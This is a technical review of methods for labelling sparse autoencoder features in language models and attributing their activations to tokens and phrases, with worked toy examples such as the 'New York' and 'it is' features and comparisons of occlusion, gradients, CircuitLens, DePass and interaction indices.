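| "the word 'is'" | 86% | about 100% |
| "the phrase 'it is'" | 100% | 50% to 100% |
| "impersonal statements" | 70% | 50% to 75% |

On fuzzing, by contrast, the wrong description can beat the right one. "The word 'is'" scores almost perfectly, because the correct mark is always on "is" and a random one rarely is. Every text in the test activates the feature and therefore contains "it is", so the test can hardly reveal that the description omits "it". "The phrase 'it is'" does as well if the judge accepts a mark on "is" alone. If the judge requires marks on both words, it rejects all the texts, even the correctly marked ones, and the score drops to 50%. "Impersonal statements" reaches 75% at best, when the judge guesses that the verb should be marked, and 50% when it ignores the marks.

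Detection ranks the descriptions correctly here only because "is" is so common. Suppose "belt" occurs once in 20,000 tokens. The 20 random texts contain 640 tokens in total, so the chance that any of them contains "belt" is only about 3%. The descriptions "belt" and "under someone's belt" would then both score close to 100%. To distinguish them, detection needs close negative examples, such as sentences about leather belts.

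A better description of feature 4542 would be "the word 'is' directly after 'it'". It gives both the token the feature activates on and the word that must come before it, so it should do well on both tests.

The description "impersonal statements" could get too high a clarity score, because a model asked to write such statements would probably produce many sentences like "It is important to rest", which activate the feature. This description might even score higher on faithfulness than the others. Feature 4542 makes words like "advised" and "recommended" more likely, so amplifying it should produce more impersonal recommendations, but not necessarily more cases of "it is". A description can be accurate about what activates a feature but uninformative about how the feature affects the output, or the reverse.

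Real judges are less reliable than the one in this example. EleutherAI reports that its judge "utterly fails" on texts with wrong marks, even though the marks were on random tokens. EleutherAI also found no correlation between detection and fuzzing scores for descriptions based on randomly sampled texts.

### Labels that are too broad, and labels that lose the word

Published labels err in both directions. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that GPT-5, working through Neuronpedia, had described as "third-person singular present-tense verbs". A sentence written to fit that description, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, produced an activation of 0. The paper's own system described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing invented titles such as "The Dog Hates Mondays" produced an activation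 of 12.44, more than four times the highest value stored on Neuronpedia.

GPT-5's label gets the grammatical form right but leaves out the word "Hates" and its setting in a film title. We should be careful with the new label too, because the published comparison doesn't include "Hates" outside a title, or a film title without "Hates". The feature may respond to the capitalized word whether or not it appears in a film title.

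To produce such labels, He and colleagues train a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without using any activating texts. They first train it on Neuronpedia's descriptions. The model then generates several descriptions for each new feature, and another model writes texts from each description. A description's score is the highest activation that any of its texts reaches. He and colleagues then train the describing model to favor higher-scoring descriptions.

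A wrong description like "belt" would therefore score low, because most texts about belts would not activate the feature. The description of one feature in Gemma-2-9B changed from "HTML tags and their attributes", which never led to an activating text, to the tags for superscript, which always did. But the score doesn't penalize a description that is too narrow. For feature 4542, "it is advised" would score about as high as "it is", because both lead to texts that contain "it is".

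Meng and colleagues also train a model to describe features from their decoder directions, and they give several examples in which the simple token reading fits better than Neuronpedia's label:

| What the top passages share | Neuronpedia's label | SAEVerbalizer's label |
|---|---|---|
| "forever" | lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
| "sometimes" | introduces contingencies | sometimes |
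| "nasty" | describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty |
| "lively" | energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |
| mostly "guess what" | guessing or asking questions | guess what |

In the first four rows, Neuronpedia's label names a theme instead of a single word. The last row is a phrase, and its specific wording also fits better than the theme. So always preferring the more contextual description would be the wrong way to fix the problem with phrases.

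These are selected cases, and the evidence comes from the strongest activations. If a feature activates at 10 on "forever" and at 4 on "eternal", its top passages could all contain "forever" and Neuronpedia's broader label would still be partly right. Some of SAEVerbalizer's labels also include words that can't have caused the activation. In the "lively" case, the most active token is always "lively", in passages about debates and music as well as places, so "atmosphere" is probably only one of the words that often follow it. The label "utmost importance", for a feature active on "utmost", has the same problem.

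Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, the top passages had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Only 11.5% of the 200 features therefore had both a clear pattern and an accurate label, mostly because so few had a clear pattern. The researchers did not separate labels that missed a phrase from labels that were wrong for other reasons.

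The main test of SAEVerbalizer can't distinguish a label for a whole phrase from a label for one token in it. A judging model compares SAEVerbalizer's label with Neuronpedia's and counts them as agreeing if one is a subset of the other, so "belt" and "under someone's belt" would probably agree.

### Activity at seemingly arbitrary positions

Focusing too closely on single tokens can lead to wrong descriptions, but one critic of standard SAEs has raised the opposite objection, that labels for whole texts hide what happens at individual tokens. For example, the texts that activate a feature most may all be about the agency of AI systems, so the feature gets the label "AI agency". But within each text, the feature switches on and off with no obvious pattern. A more accurate label would be "active at seemingly random positions in texts about AI agency".

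Many meaningful properties, such as being written in English, hold for a whole passage, but SAE training penalizes feature values at each position separately. A feature with the value 2 across a passage of 100 tokens adds 200λ to the loss, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Training should therefore favour features that are active only where they reduce the reconstruction error by more than they add to the penalty. A property of the whole passage could then appear as activity on scattered tokens because of how the SAE was trained, not because of anything in the text.

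If this is right, detection scores can be badly misleading. Detection tests only whether the label predicts that a text activates the feature somewhere, so "AI agency" could score very well. Fuzzing would expose the problem, at least with a competent judge, because the label doesn't indicate which tokens should be marked.

For some features, the highlighted position looks arbitrary because earlier, unhighlighted tokens cause the activity, as with "climate" in the DePass example. Methods such as CircuitLens can show the describing model these earlier tokens.

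But finding an earlier cause isn't always enough. Attention can bring information from "climate" to every later position, so if the feature is active on "environmental" but inactive on the next word, "climate" alone doesn't explain the difference. The explanation must also include the property of the current token, or of the attention from it, that makes the feature active there. It should then predict where the feature is active in new texts.

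The reply fails if no such rule exists and the difference comes from the SAE itself. If the sum inside the ReLU falls from 0.1 at one word to −0.1 at the next, the feature switches off even though the model's state has barely changed in that direction. With a top-k rule, a feature can switch off even when its own sum stays the same, because other features have grown larger and pushed it out of the top k. One way to check is to retrain the SAE with a different penalty or a different k and find the closest matching feature. If that feature is active at different positions in the same text, with the same language model, no earlier token can account for the original pattern.

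## How can a feature's activation be traced to individual earlier tokens?

Input attribution methods define a token's "contribution" to a feature's value differently, so the same token can get quite different scores. We write f(x) for the feature's value at the chosen position, where x is the text up to and including that position.

We can work out the scores by hand for the made-up "New York" feature from the first section. "New" and "York" each add 3 to the sum inside the ReLU and the bias is −4, so the feature's value at "York" is 2.

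### Replacing one token at a time

The most direct method is occlusion. We replace one token s with something neutral, run the model again and record how far the feature's value drops:

occlusion(s) = f(x) − f(x with s replaced)

If we replace either word, the feature's value falls from 2 to 0, so both words score 2. The scores add up to 4, twice the feature's original value. Repetition can make the scores too low instead. If a paragraph mentions the climate twice, a feature for that topic may stay active when we remove either mention, so both score close to 0.

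Each score accurately describes the effect of changing that one token, but the score depends on which token replaces it. Feature 4542 had different values after a comma, after "then" and after the fragment "undes", so even tokens with no visible connection to a feature can shift its value. Deleting the token isn't neutral either, because it moves every later token one position earlier.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, turned occlusion into an automatic procedure for describing neurons. They applied it to every MLP neuron in a six-layer model, 3,072 per layer. In each text that strongly activates a neuron, the procedure finds the most active token and tries it without any context. It then adds the preceding tokens one at a time, moving left, until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text. Next, it replaces each token of this shortened text with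 a padding token and computes

importance(s) = 1 − (activation with s replaced) / (original activation)

If the activation falls from 10 to 2, for example, the importance is 0.8. The published formula inverts the fraction, which contradicts the accompanying explanation. A small language model then generates substitutes for the important tokens, and the procedure keeps those that preserve at least half of the activation.

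The result is a graph in which the important earlier tokens lead to the active token, with placeholders where any token will do. One graph shows a neuron that activates on "except" when certain words come before it. Researchers can search these graphs for a particular word, or use them to predict activations on new text without a judging model.

The rule about half of the activation can cut a phrase short. If a neuron reaches 6 on "basis of" and 10 on "on the basis of", the procedure would stop before it reached "on the" and produce a graph only for "basis of".

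Foote and colleagues compared the graphs with a lookup table that predicts activity from the current token alone:

| | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 45% | 89% | 20% | 81% |
| Graph with context | 67% | 84% | 38% | 68% |

Precision is the share of predicted activations that occurred, and recall is the share of actual activations that the method predicted. The lookup table finds most activations but also predicts many that don't occur, as we would expect if neurons depend on more than the current token. The graphs correct some of these errors but do much worse in the last layer. Both tests used only passages from the neurons' top 20.

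The neurons in later layers also needed longer context. When Foote and colleagues removed the preceding tokens step by step, the average activation changed more gradually in later layers, although single neurons tended to change in jumps. One neuron in the fifth layer needed the words "category: reptiles" and, at a varying distance, the fragment "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for a family of geckos. Another neuron responded to almost any sequence of tokens that occurred for the second time, so its graph contains many unrelated tokens.

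### Gradients

Occlusion takes one run of the model per token. A gradient gives scores for all tokens from a single forward and backward pass. If e_s is the embedding of token s, the simplest version is

gradient × input(s) = e_s · ∂f/∂e_s

The gradient describes how f responds to a tiny change in the embedding, and the multiplication extrapolates from this to the whole embedding. In the "New York" example, both words score 3. The total of 6 exceeds the feature's value because the method leaves out the bias. When the sum inside the ReLU is negative, the gradient and all the scores are zero, so the method can't show why a feature stayed inactive, for instance on "York" in "the Duke of York".

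Integrated gradients avoids part of this problem by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts from a baseline input e′, such as embeddings made up of zeros, and leads in a straight line to the actual input e:

IG(s) = (e_s − e′_s) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂e_s at [e′ + α(e − e′)] dα

If the attention weights stay the same along the path, the sum inside the ReLU in our example is 6α − 4 at a fraction α of the way. The sum is positive only when α is above 2/3, so the gradient is zero for the first two thirds of the path. Each word therefore gets an attribution of 3 × 1/3 = 1.

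| Method | Score for "New" | Score for "York" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only integrated gradients guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the feature's value on the actual input and its value on the baseline. This makes each score easy to read as a token's share of that difference, but the shares aren't necessarily right, since a different baseline can produce different ones.

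Hong and colleagues give examples of odd scores from integrated gradients. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris", the method assigned 0.84 to "capital", 0.14 to "of" and 0.00 to "France". In a prompt that listed fruits with their colours and ended in "apple:", it assigned 0.98 to the colon after "banana". These scores are for the model's output, not for an SAE feature. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate the advantages of their own method, DePass, but a score of zero for "France" is still hard to accept.

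Some SAEs can be linked to the input only through methods like these. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) train an SAE on one vector per sentence. In models that predict the next token, this vector comes from the token just before the label. Each feature then has a single value for the whole sentence, so an activation map would have only one position to highlight. Le Bail and colleagues describe gradient-based token attributions as often unstable, and note that few methods go beyond simple integrated gradients to link such features to both the input sentence and the model's output.

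### Contributions through an attention head

Instead of treating the model as one function, we can look at what each attention head delivers. The calculation for feature 4542 used this idea with an approximation of the MLP. For a feature that reads the residual stream directly, the encoder direction w takes the place of that approximation:

contribution_h(s → t) = a_h(t, s) × (w · O_h x_s)

The first factor is the attention weight, and the second measures how strongly the information brought from s points in the feature's direction. If the weight on "New" is 0.6 and the second factor is 5, "New" contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3. Attention weights alone are a poor guide to a token's contribution, because even a token with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if the information from it is irrelevant to the feature.

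However, the formula scores positions rather than tokens, and after a few layers the vector at a position contains information about much more than its own token. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) split the internal vectors of GPT-2 small into parts that depend on each other as little as possible. To find out what a part represents, they searched for other passages in which it was nearly the same. After the fifth layer, at one occurrence of the word "a", one part represented the current token and another represented the word before it, "under". Two more represented the position in the text and the text's topic, which was licences and permissions.

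Tracing a feature's activation through attention heads can give a phrase's last token credit for the whole phrase. Suppose a feature is active on "mayor" in "the New York mayor". By the middle layers, the vector at "York" probably contains information about both words of the name, so a head can move that information to "mayor" from "York" alone. "York" would then get nearly all the credit and "New" almost none, even though the feature might be inactive without "New". We should expect more of a phrase's credit to fall on its last token when the head is in a later layer. The studies discussed here don't measure how often this happens, but it follows from the evidence that models assemble words and names at their last token in early layers.

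### CircuitLens

CircuitLens applies this formula to large numbers of transcoder features and uses the results to write descriptions. Golimblevskaia and colleagues first collect 100 texts per feature from its whole range of activation, with extra weight on the rare strong activations. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. For each text, calculate the contribution of every pair of attention head and source token, and select the pairs whose contribution is unusually large compared with the rest.
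2. Hide everything in the text except the token where the feature is active and the tokens in the selected pairs.
3. Group the texts by how the model computed the feature in each of them.
4. Have a language model describe each group from the remaining words, and then merge the descriptions into one.

For the third step, CircuitLens lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed strongly in each text. It measures the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of entries they share by the number of distinct entries across both lists. The entry for a head includes the distance between the source token and the active token, so a head that always attends to the previous word produces the same entry in every text, while one that attends to a topic word at varying distances produces different entries. CircuitLens discards entries that occur in too few texts. This should make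 the grouping better suited to fixed phrases than to topics, though Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't test that.

The describing model receives only the remaining fragments, with the most active token marked. It is instructed to look for repeated words, punctuation and positions before considering meaning. This is almost the opposite of telling it to focus on the marked token and ignore the context.

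Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B shows how tracing activations to earlier tokens can help. An activation map highlights words for various things and people. The words within a group have something in common, but no general pattern emerges. The tokens that contribute most through attention are earlier mentions of the same thing, or words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter" that present it as already known. So the feature, like the CircuitLens example in the first section, seems to respond to references back to something.

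Feature 612 in layer 21 is harder to summarise. In one group of texts, mostly about anatomy, it is often active on "and", "our", "in" or "the", which don't indicate the subject. A second group contains expressions with dashes, and a third contains medical texts with abbreviations or the "@" sign. A description based on the strongest activations would probably cover only one of these groups.

CircuitLens scores each word separately, but the remaining fragments can still contain several words of a phrase. If "on", "the" and "basis" all contribute strongly when a feature is active on "of", the describing model receives the full phrase "on the basis of". But a word whose contribution isn't unusually large is removed, even if the feature needs it. When all the words remain, the fragment doesn't show whether the feature needs them together or whether each one adds a little to the activation by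 itself.

Some fragments also mix causes with effects. CircuitLens can include words that come after the active token if the feature made them more likely. In the fragment "in a blue frock", from a feature active on colour words, "in" and "a" contributed to the activation on "blue", but "frock" could not have because it comes later.

For this colour feature, the extra work makes little difference. The CircuitLens description mentions colour adjectives that often describe clothing, plus adjectives for materials, but a description from highlighted texts had already mentioned colours of clothing and objects. The grouping also depends on a setting that researchers choose. A strict setting puts white clothes in one group and green or black containers in another, and leaves white flowers and a grey mouse ungrouped. Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider a single group clearer in this case.

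In their evaluation, they used the measures from Puri and colleagues and compared CircuitLens with those researchers' own method, which highlights tokens in the top passages. Averaged over the ten layers tested, the scores were:

| Method | Text used | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens, whole range of activation | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens, strongest activations | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
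| Highlighting | 2.3 billion tokens, strongest activations | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On the same text, CircuitLens does better than the highlighting method on all three measures, with by far the largest improvement on clarity. This is encouraging for attributing features to phrases, because clarity is the measure that revealed the problem with describing "under someone's belt" as "belt". But CircuitLens also differs from the highlighting method in its grouping and its instructions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from tracing earlier tokens.

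With the smaller collection, CircuitLens does worse than highlighting on average, and its responsiveness and purity are lower in every layer. The sampling changed along with the amount of text, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Adding the tokens found by WeightLens, together with words the feature made more likely, raised average clarity on the smaller collection to 0.51.

Tracing did not solve the hardest cases. In layer 12, where most features depend on very specific contexts, clarity reached only 0.27 even with the large collection, compared with 0.17 for highlighting. The method is also fairly compute-intensive. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features took about 8 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, after 5 hours of preparation. So far the method works only for transcoders, though Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that gradients could extend it to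 SAEs.

### DePass

DePass, the method behind the "climate" example in the first section, handles the "New York mayor" problem by keeping each token's part of a vector separate. At the start, the vector at "York" has only a "York" part. When an attention head brings information from "New" to "York", DePass stores it as a "New" part, which keeps that label when a later head carries it to "mayor". At the SAE's layer, DePass projects each part onto the feature's direction to get that token's share of the activation.

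Attention is easy to divide in this way once its weights are fixed, because the head then simply adds up weighted vectors. MLP neurons are harder, since their output isn't a sum of separate effects. DePass takes the neuron's actual output and divides it according to a softmax. If u is the neuron's input direction and x_m is the part for token m,

share(m) = exp(u · x_m) / Σ_j exp(u · x_j)

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a heuristic and defend it by its results. In tests of Llama-2-7b-chat on factual questions, removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores changed the probability of the answer by 80.8% on average, compared with 64.8% and 59.4% for two linear rules.

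The rule can still give strange shares. Suppose "New" and "York" each contribute 3 to a neuron's input and 28 other tokens contribute nothing. The exponential of 3 is about 20 and that of 0 is 1, so the 28 irrelevant tokens together get 28 / (20 + 20 + 28), or about 41%, of the neuron's output. A token that reduces the neuron's input also gets a small positive share instead of a negative one.

In one of their case studies, the prompt begins "Avocado toast, a simple yet trendy breakfast option," and the SAE feature, again from Llama-3.1-8B, has the label "the context of simplicity in various contexts":

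| Source | Share at "yet" | Share at the comma after "option" |
|---|---|---|
| "simple" | 5.84 | 1.70 |
| "toast" | 1.92 | 0.81 |
| "yet" | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Marker at the start of the text | −1.38 | −1.89 |
| Feature's value | 7.41 | 3.53 |

Hong and colleagues attribute the activation mainly to "simple". This is convincing at "yet", where "simple" accounts for 79% of the activation, but less so at the comma, where it accounts for only 48%. The four sources listed for the comma add up to just 1.36 of 3.53, so much of the activation there must come from other sources. The start marker's negative shares are hard to interpret because every text begins with the same marker.

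The table also doesn't show whether the feature responds to "simple" or to the phrase "simple yet". "Yet" contributes only a small share of the activation at its own position, but a small contribution can be enough to push a feature over its threshold. Replacing "yet" with another word would be more informative than any division of the activation into shares.

The most systematic evidence for tracing comes from an experiment with linear probes, which, like SAE features, have directions in the model's internal vectors. Hong and colleagues trained probes to detect untruthful statements, gave the models questions together with false information, and compared two ways of removing the misleading words. TACS, an existing method, removes the tokens where the probes signal untruth, just as someone reading an activation map would look at where a feature activates. DePass removes the same number of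 tokens, but chooses those that contribute most to the probes' signals.

On one set of factual questions, the false information had reduced Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy to 10.2%. Removing tokens by location raised it to 25.7%, and removing them by contribution raised it to 43.1%. Contribution also did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, with the two exceptions being Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. So the place where a signal appears is often not the best place to look for its cause.

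DePass can also treat several tokens as one source from the start. In a sentence about Catalonia, the pieces "Catal" and "onia" scored 6.16 and 1.27 for the model's output, or 7.43 in total, while the word scored 6.38 as a single source. The totals differ because the softmax rule depends on how we group the tokens, even though DePass divides the output completely in both cases.

### What fixed attention and linear approximations miss

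CircuitLens and DePass both treat the attention weights as fixed, so they leave out a token's effect on where a head attends, as with "change" in the climate example.

In the "New York" example, suppose the head gives "New" a weight of 0.6 when the current word is "York" and 0.1 when it is "Jersey". With the second factor still at 5, "New" contributes 3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The difference of 2.5 depends on both "New" and "York", but a method with fixed weights credits all 3 to "New", so its scores don't show this joint effect.

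A well-studied case in GPT-2 small shows that this happens. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". As Huang and Hahn explain, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and others pass this information to the end of the sentence. There, it steers the attention of the heads that copy names away from the first "John" and towards "Mary". With the attention weights fixed, what these heads copy is attributed to "Mary", and the second "John" gets no attribution for directing them there.

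Methods with fixed weights can still be useful, even for sentences like this one. Hong and colleagues tested DePass on the same task with a larger model, Llama-2-13b-chat. Removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest affected the answer more than removing those chosen by gradients or attention weights. But the test covers only the highest-ranked tokens, and a token that only influences attention could be missing from the ranking.

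Gradients can account for changes in the attention weights, but only those caused by small changes in the token vectors. If a head gives almost all its weight to one token, a tiny change in the vectors hardly affects the weights, so the gradient through them is close to zero. Replacing a whole word could still redirect the head's attention completely.

The MLP causes a similar problem. Feature 10996 of the GELU-1L SAE responds to "'t", as in "don't". The linear approximation that worked for feature 4542 attributed a total of only 0.34 to all other tokens. When the researchers replaced the attention layer's output, however, the feature's value changed by 1.1226, more than three times as much. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because attention at "'t" also brings in information from "'t" itself. But because the MLP is nonlinear, an approximation based on tiny changes can easily underestimate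 the effect of changing the whole attention output.

Occlusion avoids these blind spots because the model recalculates both the attention weights and the MLP's output after each replacement, so it is a useful check on the other methods. If DePass assigns a token a small share but replacing that token switches the feature off, the token may be changing the attention weights, or its small contribution may be enough to push the feature over a threshold.

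## How does attribution to a whole phrase differ from adding up its tokens?

Even occlusion gives only one score per token. To see what such scores leave out, we can give the two words of the made-up "New York" feature unequal weights:

f = ReLU(2·New + 3·York − 4)

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if replaced with something neutral. With both words present, the sum inside the ReLU is 1, so the feature's value is 1. The sum is −1 with only "York", −2 with only "New", and −4 with neither, so the feature's value is 0 in all three cases.

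### Six ways to score the same feature

| Method | "New" | "York" | Both words as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation map | 0 | 1 | – |
| Removing one word | 1 | 1 | – |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 3 | – |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Removing the phrase | – | – | 1 |

The sum inside the ReLU is positive only in the last fifth of the path, so integrated gradients assign each word a fifth of its weight.

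The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a token's effect over every order in which we could add the tokens. If we add "New" first, it contributes 0 and "York" then contributes 1. If we add "York" first, it is the other way round, so each word gets 0.5. For a text of d tokens, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, give the general formula:

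φ_i = Σ_S [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / (d · C(d−1, |S|))

The sum runs over all sets S of tokens that don't include token i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

Each row of the table is correct by its own definition, but a reader could draw different conclusions from each. From the gradient methods, a reader might conclude that "York" matters more than "New", although the feature is inactive if either word is missing. The unequal weights only make a difference in other contexts. For example, if another word in the text added 1.5 to the sum, "York" alone would activate the feature but "New" alone would not.

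### Needing both words or either one

Now take a feature for New York City as a topic, which is fully active once the text has mentioned Manhattan or Brooklyn. Mentioning both doesn't raise its value any further. A third feature has no threshold, and each of two words simply adds 0.5. The Shapley values are the same for all three features:

| Feature | First word only | Second word only | Both | Neither | Shapley values | Interaction |
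|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Each word adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The last column shows the pairwise interaction:

I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

The interaction between two words is positive when their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when one word makes the other redundant. We can also calculate it by adding the effects of removing each word and subtracting the effect of removing both. This gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the "New York" feature and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the topic feature. For one pair of words in one text, four runs of the model are enough to tell the three features apart.

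Removing the whole phrase lowers the activation from 1 to 0 in all three cases, so we can detect a joint effect only by comparing the phrase's score with the scores for its parts.

The interaction is also a stricter test than the first section's definition of a phrase feature, which required the phrase to activate the feature clearly more than any of its tokens does. The third feature meets that definition because its value doubles when both words are present, but its interaction is zero, so a list of token scores explains it well. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) derives a similar condition for its own token scores, which are approximately additive when interactions between tokens are small compared with their separate effects.

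The interaction also depends on whether we measure it before or after the ReLU. For the sum inside the ReLU of the "New York" feature, it is 1 − (−2) − (−1) + (−4) = 0, so the whole interaction in the feature's activation comes from the SAE's threshold. In a real model, a nonzero interaction in that sum would show that the language model had already combined the words before the SAE was applied. It would be worth reporting the interaction both before and after the ReLU.

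Some methods measure interactions with second derivatives, which show how the effect of one input changes as another input changes. Baniecki and colleagues point out that these derivatives are zero in standard ReLU networks. The toy feature's slope, for example, is constant on either side of the threshold, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Such a method would give an interaction of zero, even though the feature activates only when both words are present.

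Baniecki and colleagues instead ask how much one token's presence changes another's attribution. For the feature that needs both words, the 0.5 for "New" is 0 for the word alone plus 0.5 from the presence of "York". For the topic feature, the 0.5 for "Manhattan" is 1 for the word alone minus 0.5 because "Brooklyn" is also present.

Two words in a phrase can affect each other's importance differently. In a prompt for Google's language model Gemma 3, the presence of "embolism" raised the importance of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would have raised the importance of "embolism". A single score for the pair would not show this difference. These attributions are for the model's response, not for an SAE feature, and Baniecki and colleagues describe their language-model examples as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

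### Phrases of three or more words

In a phrase of more than two tokens, the interaction of a pair depends on which other tokens are present. For example, if a feature is 1 when "in", "spite" and "of" are all present and 0 otherwise, the interaction of "in" and "spite" is 1 when "of" is present and 0 when it is absent.

Interaction indices average over these cases in different ways. The Shapley–Taylor index, as Baniecki and colleagues define it for pairs, gives a weight of 2/3 to the case without the third word and 1/3 to the case with it. The pair's score is therefore 1/3. The older Shapley interaction index, whose formula appears in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), weights the two cases equally and gives 1/2. The Möbius transform doesn't average at all. For a set of tokens S, it is

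m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T)

This adds and subtracts the feature's values for all subsets of S, so that only the effect that requires every token in S remains.

| Method | Each word | Each pair | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 | – | – |
| Shapley–Taylor index for pairs | 0 | 1/3 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Möbius transform | 0 | 0 | 1 |

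Scores for pairs can thus have the same problem as scores for single tokens. The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs divides the effect of the three-word phrase among its three pairs, just as Shapley values divide the effect of "New York" between its two words. Only the Möbius transform assigns the entire effect to the phrase as a whole, but it has one value for every subset of the text's tokens.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several indices on a sentence that starts with "I still remember watching Satya" and ends with "completely blown away". The pair "blown" and "away" scores 0.293 on the index the paper proposes, 0.345 on the Shapley–Taylor index and 0.318 on the Shapley interaction index. It ranks second on the proposed index and first on the other two. On the proposed index, "blown" alone scores only 0.146, and "away" alone isn't among the top 15 entries. Integrated Hessians, a method based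 on second derivatives, ranks punctuation highest.

For expressions in ordinary text, the evidence is less clear. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured how pairs of tokens interact in the predictions of two models by replacing one token, the other, or both with padding. In BERT, which reads the text on both sides of the word it predicts, tokens in the same idiom or other multiword expression interacted more than the average pair. In GPT-2, this was true mainly when the two tokens were further apart and further from the predicted word. At close range, other factors seemed to matter more, and distance had the largest effect on interactions.

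BERT's interactions were weaker between pieces of the same word. Singhvi and colleagues suggest this is because such pieces are easy to predict from context. If so, a tightly bound unit may have a low interaction score because the model can predict a missing piece.

Their score also can't distinguish tokens that need each other from tokens that make each other redundant. It is the length of a vector with one interaction for each possible output word, so it is never negative. An SAE feature has only one value, so we can keep the interaction's sign.

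The amount of computation required is another obstacle. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that few of the possible interactions matter, and it reproduced model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than scores for single inputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs a tenth as many model runs. It uses the observation that interactions among many inputs usually come with interactions among some of those inputs.

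SAE features could be harder for such methods to attribute than output probabilities, because a feature's value is exactly zero on most inputs. If we keep each token with a probability of one half, a five-token phrase stays intact in only one of 32 samples on average. A feature that needs all five tokens would be inactive in the other 31, so we would learn little from them.

It is also unclear which method to use. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) found that some interaction methods performed much better than others, and that success on small artificial languages might not predict success on natural language. Likewise, a method that works on toy features like the ones above might not work on real ones.

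### Scoring the phrase as one unit

Group occlusion replaces all of a phrase's tokens at once and measures how far the feature's value drops. The opposite test keeps only the phrase and replaces everything else. Both tests give 1 for "New York", but they can disagree when something else in the text is enough to activate the feature. If a text mentions both Manhattan and Brooklyn, keeping only "Manhattan" preserves the topic feature's full activation, while removing "Manhattan" changes nothing.

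Researchers developed another kind of phrase score for older networks. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and update a running state. The method splits this state in two after every word:

h_t = β_t + γ_t

The first part, β_t, comes only from the chosen phrase. The second, γ_t, includes everything that at least partly involves other words. At the end of the text, the model's output weights turn β into a score for the phrase.

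*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) describes a later version that works for other kinds of network and applies each activation function directly to the phrase's part. If we count the toy feature's bias as belonging to the phrase, this gives ReLU(2 − 4) = 0 for "New", ReLU(3 − 4) = 0 for "York" and ReLU(5 − 4) = 1 for "New York". This version also builds a tree by merging words into phrases and phrases into longer ones. DePass does something similar to the basic decomposition when it treats "Catal" and "onia" as one source.

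A review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), lists two requirements for these methods. A phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores, and it should not depend on the surrounding text. The 2019 paper argues that contextual decomposition fails the second requirement because its calculations still use words outside the phrase. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that contextual decomposition can only approximate the contribution of particular words, because words affect the state through nonlinear operations.

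More recent work also scores pairs of phrases. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations based on single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans (runs of consecutive tokens). It uses BERT and BART classifiers that decide whether one text supports or contradicts another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reprints the comparison and gives a fact-checking example, in which an explanation might link "the most populous county in the USA" in one text to "Los Angeles County" in the other.

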